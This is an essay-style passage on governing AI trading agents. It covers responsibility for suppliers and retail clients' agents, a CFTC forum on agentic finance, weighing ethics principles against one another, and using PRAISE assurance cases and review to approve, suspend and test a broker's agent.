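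Regulators can use the regime to penalise managers who rely too much on a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money. The supplier had assured the bank that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed the supplier's work. A manager who approves a trading agent on a supplier's word takes a similar risk. Good tests and records protect the client, and they also give the manager evidence of having taken reasonable steps.

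In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the company that profited had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew. This approach suits fixed rules because the programmer chose them, but the programmer of a learning agent may not have known that such a trade was possible. A court would then have to ask what the people who trained, tested and released the agent knew.

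### Models from outside suppliers

A firm that buys a model remains responsible for it, but the supplier knows most about it. RTS 6 requires the firm to have enough knowledge and documentation of bought-in software to comply with the rules. The AFM warns that firms may be unable to reconstruct decisions if suppliers don't provide logs, version control and access to source data, and it wants contracts to require suppliers to provide them.

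Decisions made with models rented over the internet are the hardest to replay because the supplier can replace or withdraw a version, and the broker has no copy of the weights. The contract can require a fixed version, notice before any change, and continued access to old versions for as long as the broker must keep its records. A small broker may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company, and should then use the model only for work that doesn't need replaying, such as summarising research.

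The broker may also be unable to recover its losses from the supplier. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to the annual fee of €50,000 and a fault in its model costs €4.2 million, the broker has to bear almost all of that loss. The EU's new product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and does not cover a firm's trading losses.

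### Retail clients' own agents

When a private investor connects an agent built on a language model to a brokerage account, the broker receives the orders under the investor's login and will usually treat them as the investor's own. The investor may not understand the agent, and its developer may have no contract with the broker. The company that supplies the model may not know that the model is being used to trade.

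AFM proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. If the agent creates further agents, they would inherit its regulatory status. This would ensure somebody always answers for the agent, but a private investor might well be the sponsor, and investors often know least about the software. AFM also suggests that responsibility should rest with those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or benefit from an agent. These could be five different parties, and AFM doesn't explain how they would share a loss.

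A fairer division of responsibility would follow what each party controls. The developer would answer for defects in the agent, the broker for the limits on the account, and the client for their instructions and chosen level of risk. For general-purpose chatbots that give investment advice, AFM suggests standard disclosures, which would warn clients without giving them anyone to claim against.

### Agents with their own wallets

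A retail client's agent still trades through a broker, which knows who the client is. An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet may not need a broker, because anyone or anything that holds the wallet's secret key can move the money.

The US futures regulator, the CFTC, discussed such agents at its Frontier Forum on 28 October 2026. It had announced the event in September as the first in a series of public roundtables, this one on AI and agentic finance (CFTC, 2026). One session was to consider which requirements might apply when an agent acts for a market participant (EconoTimes, *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum*, 2026). The agenda contained questions but no regulatory decisions. Most of the listed speakers came from companies and industry groups, so the people who might lose money to a faulty agent had little representation.

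The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, used the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether (locks up the cryptocurrency to help run the network) and spends the rewards on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether its developer has to register, who answers for what it does, and how a regulator would find out which customer it trades for. In his view, today's rules take it for granted that regulators know who every participant is and what part it plays. He also thought agents could give smaller traders and businesses the kind of risk management that institutions have. He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

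The agency had already taken up the question about developers in March, when Selig told staff to give guidance on registration for those whose software never holds customers' assets, according to Willkie's *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency's Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Someone who publishes free code can't control who uses it, so registering every author would be excessive. But a developer who can update or stop the refrigerator's agent, or who takes a fee from its trades, is well placed to answer for it.

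The CFTC has already acted against software without an obvious owner. In 2023 it won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a group that governed a trading protocol by member vote, after nobody appeared in court to defend the group. A federal court treated the group as a legal person and ordered it to pay $643,542. Collecting such a penalty from an anonymous developer with no money would be much harder.

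Regulators may do better to act where agents connect to the rest of the financial system. The AFM observes that agents trading directly with one another could amount to a trading venue that needs authorisation under European law. Most agents' owners also want to convert their cryptocurrency into ordinary money eventually, and the exchange that converts it can refuse any agent without a named sponsor.

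## Settling conflicts between the principles and approving a trader for use

The person accountable for a trading agent will sometimes have to fall short of one principle to follow another. Thiebes and colleagues require a system to fulfil all five, which doesn't help an approver choose between them.

### Where the principles pull apart

If a trader at the broker approved each of the pension fund's 500 orders, people would keep close control, but the delays could cost the fund €10,000. Autonomy, which favours the approvals, therefore conflicts with beneficence, which favours speed. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes the same conflict in British hospitals that use Dora, a program that telephones patients after cataract surgery. Dora can call 80 patients at once, but clinicians can't intervene in that many calls.

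Explicability is a reason to tell people how the agent trades, but a rival that knows the method can buy ahead of the agent, which cost the fund €7,500 in the earlier example. The broker can avoid much of this conflict by giving the fund and the regulator full records after the market closes, and everyone else a general description. It still has to keep the method secret, because the fund will trade again.

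The client's gain is largely the counterparty's loss. Sellers can fairly object to being deceived, but they have little reason to object when a buyer waits for a good price.

Suddenly stopping a faulty agent protects the fund but leaves sellers with one fewer buyer, so non-maleficence counts both for and against stopping it. The earlier answer was to stop a faulty agent at once and only slow down a working one. If nobody can tell whether the agent is faulty, the broker should stop it, because the market can usually function without a buyer that accounts for a tenth of trading, while a fault may keep growing.

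### Why the framework has no ranking

Floridi and Cowls took four of their principles from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treat each principle as binding unless a weightier one overrides it. They don't rank the principles in advance because each one's weight depends on the case.

A fixed ranking of the principles would work badly in trading. Always putting autonomy first would require a person to approve every order, and always putting beneficence first would let the agent break the fund's price limit whenever it expected to save money. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines say that conflicts between principles have no fixed solution, but that some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off.

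### Minimums, weighing and fair procedure

One way to decide is to set minimums that no benefit can offset. The minimums for the fund's agent might be that it never deceives other traders, a person can always stop it, and the broker can reconstruct every decision. Minimums are quick to apply and hard to argue away when a strategy is profitable. But someone has to decide where to set them, and they don't help an approver choose between two agents that both meet them.

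Another way to settle a conflict is to add up the costs and benefits of each option. This suits small, frequent choices. It is easier in trading, where most of the effects are in euros, than in a hospital, where Kaas and colleagues found no common scale for comparing patients' health with clinicians' professional skills. But the total doesn't necessarily show who bears the costs, so a manipulation that saves the fund €5,000 and costs the sellers €4,900 would be acceptable by this method.

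The broker can also ask the people affected, or others who can speak for them, to agree on terms. This brings in objections that the broker's staff might miss, and gives the losers more reason to accept the result. But the process is slow, and the best-funded participants may dominate. Sellers on an exchange are also anonymous and change every day, though another pension fund could represent them reasonably well, because over the years it sells about as often as it buys.

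The broker needs all three methods. It should consult the people affected when it sets the minimums, reject any agent that falls below one, and weigh costs and benefits among the agents that remain. If one group gains and another loses, the broker should consult the people affected again, because an overall gain doesn't justify the second group's losses.

### Paying one basis point for a readable model

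Suppose the broker can run the fund's order with a neural network or with a decision tree that staff can read, and the tree costs one basis point more, or €2,500. Explicability favours the tree, but beneficence favours the network because it is cheaper.

The broker should first check that the difference is real. Detecting it in live trading would take about 56,000 orders with each model, so the broker has to rely mainly on simulation. Suppose it runs both models over the same 400 simulated days, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 8 basis points. The standard error is 8 ÷ √400 = 0.4 basis points, so the true gap is probably between 0.2 and 1.8 basis points, or €500 to €4,500. Running 1,600 days would halve that uncertainty.

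The broker also needs evidence that being able to read the model helps people find faults. Engineers could plant 20 faults in each model and ask reviewers to look for them. Suppose the reviewers find 18 in the tree and 11 in the network. They would then have missed 10% of the tree's faults and 45% of the network's, a gap that luck would produce only about 3% of the time.

If a missed fault costs the fund €10,000 an order and lasts a year, the tree pays for itself when faults occur more often than:

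€2,500 ÷ (0.35 × €10,000) ≈ 0.7 a year

That is about one fault every 17 months. If the tree really costs only €500 more, one fault every seven years is enough to justify it. The broker can estimate the rate from its record of past faults, though a new kind of agent may have faults more often.

The fund's trustees should decide, since their members pay the €2,500. The broker should supply the figures but not decide, because a readable model would also make the broker's work easier to defend to a regulator. If the broker wants the tree for that reason, it can offer to pay part of the extra cost.

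The trustees can't choose a network that fails a minimum requirement. AFME, a trade body for European banks, recommends in *Considerations on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2018) that the level of explanation match how critical the activity is and how it affects clients. The paper says that if an algorithm affects how client orders are filled, banks should be able to explain which criteria it used. A network whose decisions the broker can't replay would fail that test.

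### The PRAISE argument

After separate decisions like this one, an approver still has to judge the agent as a whole. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, which sets out an argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use and gives evidence for each step. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted such cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from safety to ethics and called the result PRAISE. Its top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. An objection is reasonable if it would still stand among people who were all looking for terms the others could accept. The idea comes from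 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon.

Three arguments supply the material:

- The benefit argument lists who gains, what kind of gain it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to them. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".
- The harm argument does the same for risks, including financial and psychological ones, and asks whether somebody is controlling each risk.
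- The autonomy argument covers only people close to the system. It asks whether the system pressures or deceives them, responds to considerations they would endorse, has their informed consent, and lets them stop it.

Each argument produces a table of who gets what, and the justice argument combines the three tables. The first step is to rule out any distribution in which a group bears only risk, a group bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, or anyone at risk has their autonomy unduly constrained. The next step is to check whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people discuss the distribution and adjust it until everyone can endorse it. An independent person, such as an ethicist, keeps the discussion focused on its purpose. Porter and colleagues therefore give justice priority over the other principles, calling it "first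 among equals".

In PRAISE, transparency supports the other arguments by giving people enough accurate, relevant and understandable information to check them. It isn't a core principle because too much openness can cause harm, for instance by weakening security. PRAISE leaves responsibility for a separate argument, so a broker using Floridi's five principles has to add its own argument for accountability, which is half of explicability.

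### A short case for the fund's agent

For the pension fund's agent, the top claim could be: "Nobody affected could reasonably object to our using this version of the agent, under this mandate, to buy up to 500,000 shares in a day for the fund." A full case would contain dozens of supporting claims. This short version has one for each principle:

| Principle | Claim | Evidence | Ground for refusal |
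|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The agent costs the fund less than the fixed schedule | A randomised comparison with about 3,500 orders on each side | The completed test shows no saving |
| Non-maleficence | A faulty agent can't buy more than €2 million of shares in fifteen minutes | Engineers switch off the agent's own limits and send a flood of orders to the gateway | The gateway lets the total exceed the cap |
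| Autonomy | People can stop the agent and take over the order | Timed drills with planted faults, including holiday cover | A supervisor takes more than a minute to stop it |
| Justice | The sellers lose only through honest bargaining | Simulated purchases rerun without the agent's cancelled orders | The purchases cost clearly more without those orders |
| Explicability | The broker can reconstruct any decision and name who answers for it | 1,000 replayed decisions and a signed list of owners | A replay differs and nobody can explain why, or an owner's post is empty |

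The ground for refusing approval matters most, and the broker should write it down before testing begins. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts real examples into seven broad categories and reports that published assurance cases mentioning no defeaters were common.

PRAISE's rule that no group may bear only risk is hard for any trader to satisfy. Svetlova's Spanish farmer, who owns no shares, gains nothing from the fund's purchase but could suffer in a crash. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid a human broker to trade. The rule is workable if it covers only the risk that the agent adds compared with the method it replaces. The broker could then comply by showing that its cap and its combined limit for all its agents keep that added risk close to zero. The farmer might still reasonably object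 if every broker made the same argument, and only a regulator can answer that objection.

### Approval, suspension and review

Full approval requires evidence for every claim. It should cover only the version, mandate and order size that the broker tested, and expire after a year.

A new agent can't meet that standard, because the broker can prove a saving only by letting it trade. If the other four claims hold, the broker can give partial approval, which lets the agent trade only within the randomised comparison and only for clients who have agreed to take part. All four must hold, because no saving could make up for a shortfall in any of them. With 40 suitable orders a day, the comparison's 7,000 orders would take 175 trading days, or about eight months.

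Suspension stops the agent from starting new orders. Unlike the kill switch, it can let the fallback algorithm finish the day's purchase in an orderly way. The broker should suspend the agent as soon as any ground for refusal appears, without first discussing whether it is profitable. Any of the agent's three owners should be able to suspend it, but only the approver should be able to reinstate it.

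Retraining the trader doesn't invalidate the gateway test, but the broker has to repeat the tests on savings and cancelled orders. Supervisors also need to learn how the new version normally behaves.

This is a problem for an agent that retrains every week. At 20 orders a day, each version would complete about 100 orders before being replaced, far short of the 3,500 needed. The broker can either freeze one version for eight months or test the whole routine of weekly retraining against the fixed schedule. The second test would not evaluate any single version, and its result would remain valid only while the routine stayed the same.

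Evidence also becomes outdated even when nobody retrains the agent. AFME warns that an algorithm designed with controls against market abuse may fail to recognise new forms of abuse. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI that concentrate on the decision to deploy. They point out that aerospace engineers develop the safety case from the start of design until the aircraft leaves service. The broker should therefore begin its safety case when someone writes the agent's reward formula.

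### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers.

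The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. A broker whose agent has traded through a calm year could easily make the same assumption.

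Feakins and colleagues call this failure "paper safety". They also report an objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. His worry is sound, because someone arguing that an agent is acceptable tends to look for supporting evidence. The broker can reduce this danger by committing in writing to what results would make it refuse the agent.

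Independent review can help, but independence alone was not enough in the Nimrod case, where the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. A useful reviewer runs some of the tests personally, looks for failures that the case doesn't mention, and can refuse approval. The reviewer's pay should not depend on the decision. The broker can check the reviewer's work by planting ten errors in a copy of the case and counting how many the reviewer finds.

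In *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement made two months after the inquiry's report, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included an independent authority for military airworthiness and a new approach to safety cases.

### Do principles and assurance cases change conduct?

Telling people to follow a code of ethics seems to have little effect on their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 105 professional developers and 63 students eleven workplace dilemmas. About half were told to follow the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, and their answers did not differ significantly from the others'. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected and cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students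 who recalled the scandal would write such software, but some of the other students would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this only hints that real cases persuade people better than codes do.

A reminder at the moment of decision worked better in real banks. Every bank employee in the Netherlands must swear an oath to put customers' interests first. For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained visitors to 201 advisers. The visitors asked to borrow €8,000 for a car although they had €12,000 in savings, so a loan would mainly benefit the bank. Without a reminder, 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. When the visitor first asked what the oath was for, 29.9% did. A general question about protecting customers had no such effect, and an earlier study found no effect from an ethics training programme at a Dutch bank. All the advisers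 had sworn the oath, so the experiment measured only the effect of the reminder, not of the oath itself.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics inside technology companies and found that they had little power over products. They mostly got changes made by presenting a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product quality, and concerns that fitted neither description tended to go unaddressed.

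Developers now write such commitments into instructions for AI agents. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 files that tell coding agents how to behave and found statements matching an ethical principle in 39.4% of them. Accountability appeared mainly as a requirement for human approval. The statements mostly concerned developers and maintainers, and seldom society at large. Some were just good engineering practice. Nobody has tested whether the agents follow these statements.

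There is less evidence for assurance cases. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) calls the evidence that they improve outcomes inconclusive even in safety engineering, where statistically meaningful data are hard to get. Kaas and colleagues' study of Dora was the first to apply PRAISE to a real system. Over four workshops, the team noticed that clinicians might be blamed for a program they had not chosen, a risk that had received less attention than the risks to patients. It suggested changes such as letting patients choose a human caller. But the team consisted of university researchers and staff from Dora's developer, with patients' representatives due to join later. The interim report also doesn't say whether anyone adopted the changes.

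A broker can apply the better-supported findings with little effort. The screen where the approver signs could list the five grounds for refusal, with a field for the latest test result under each. The head of trading risk, who can refuse the agent, should sign.
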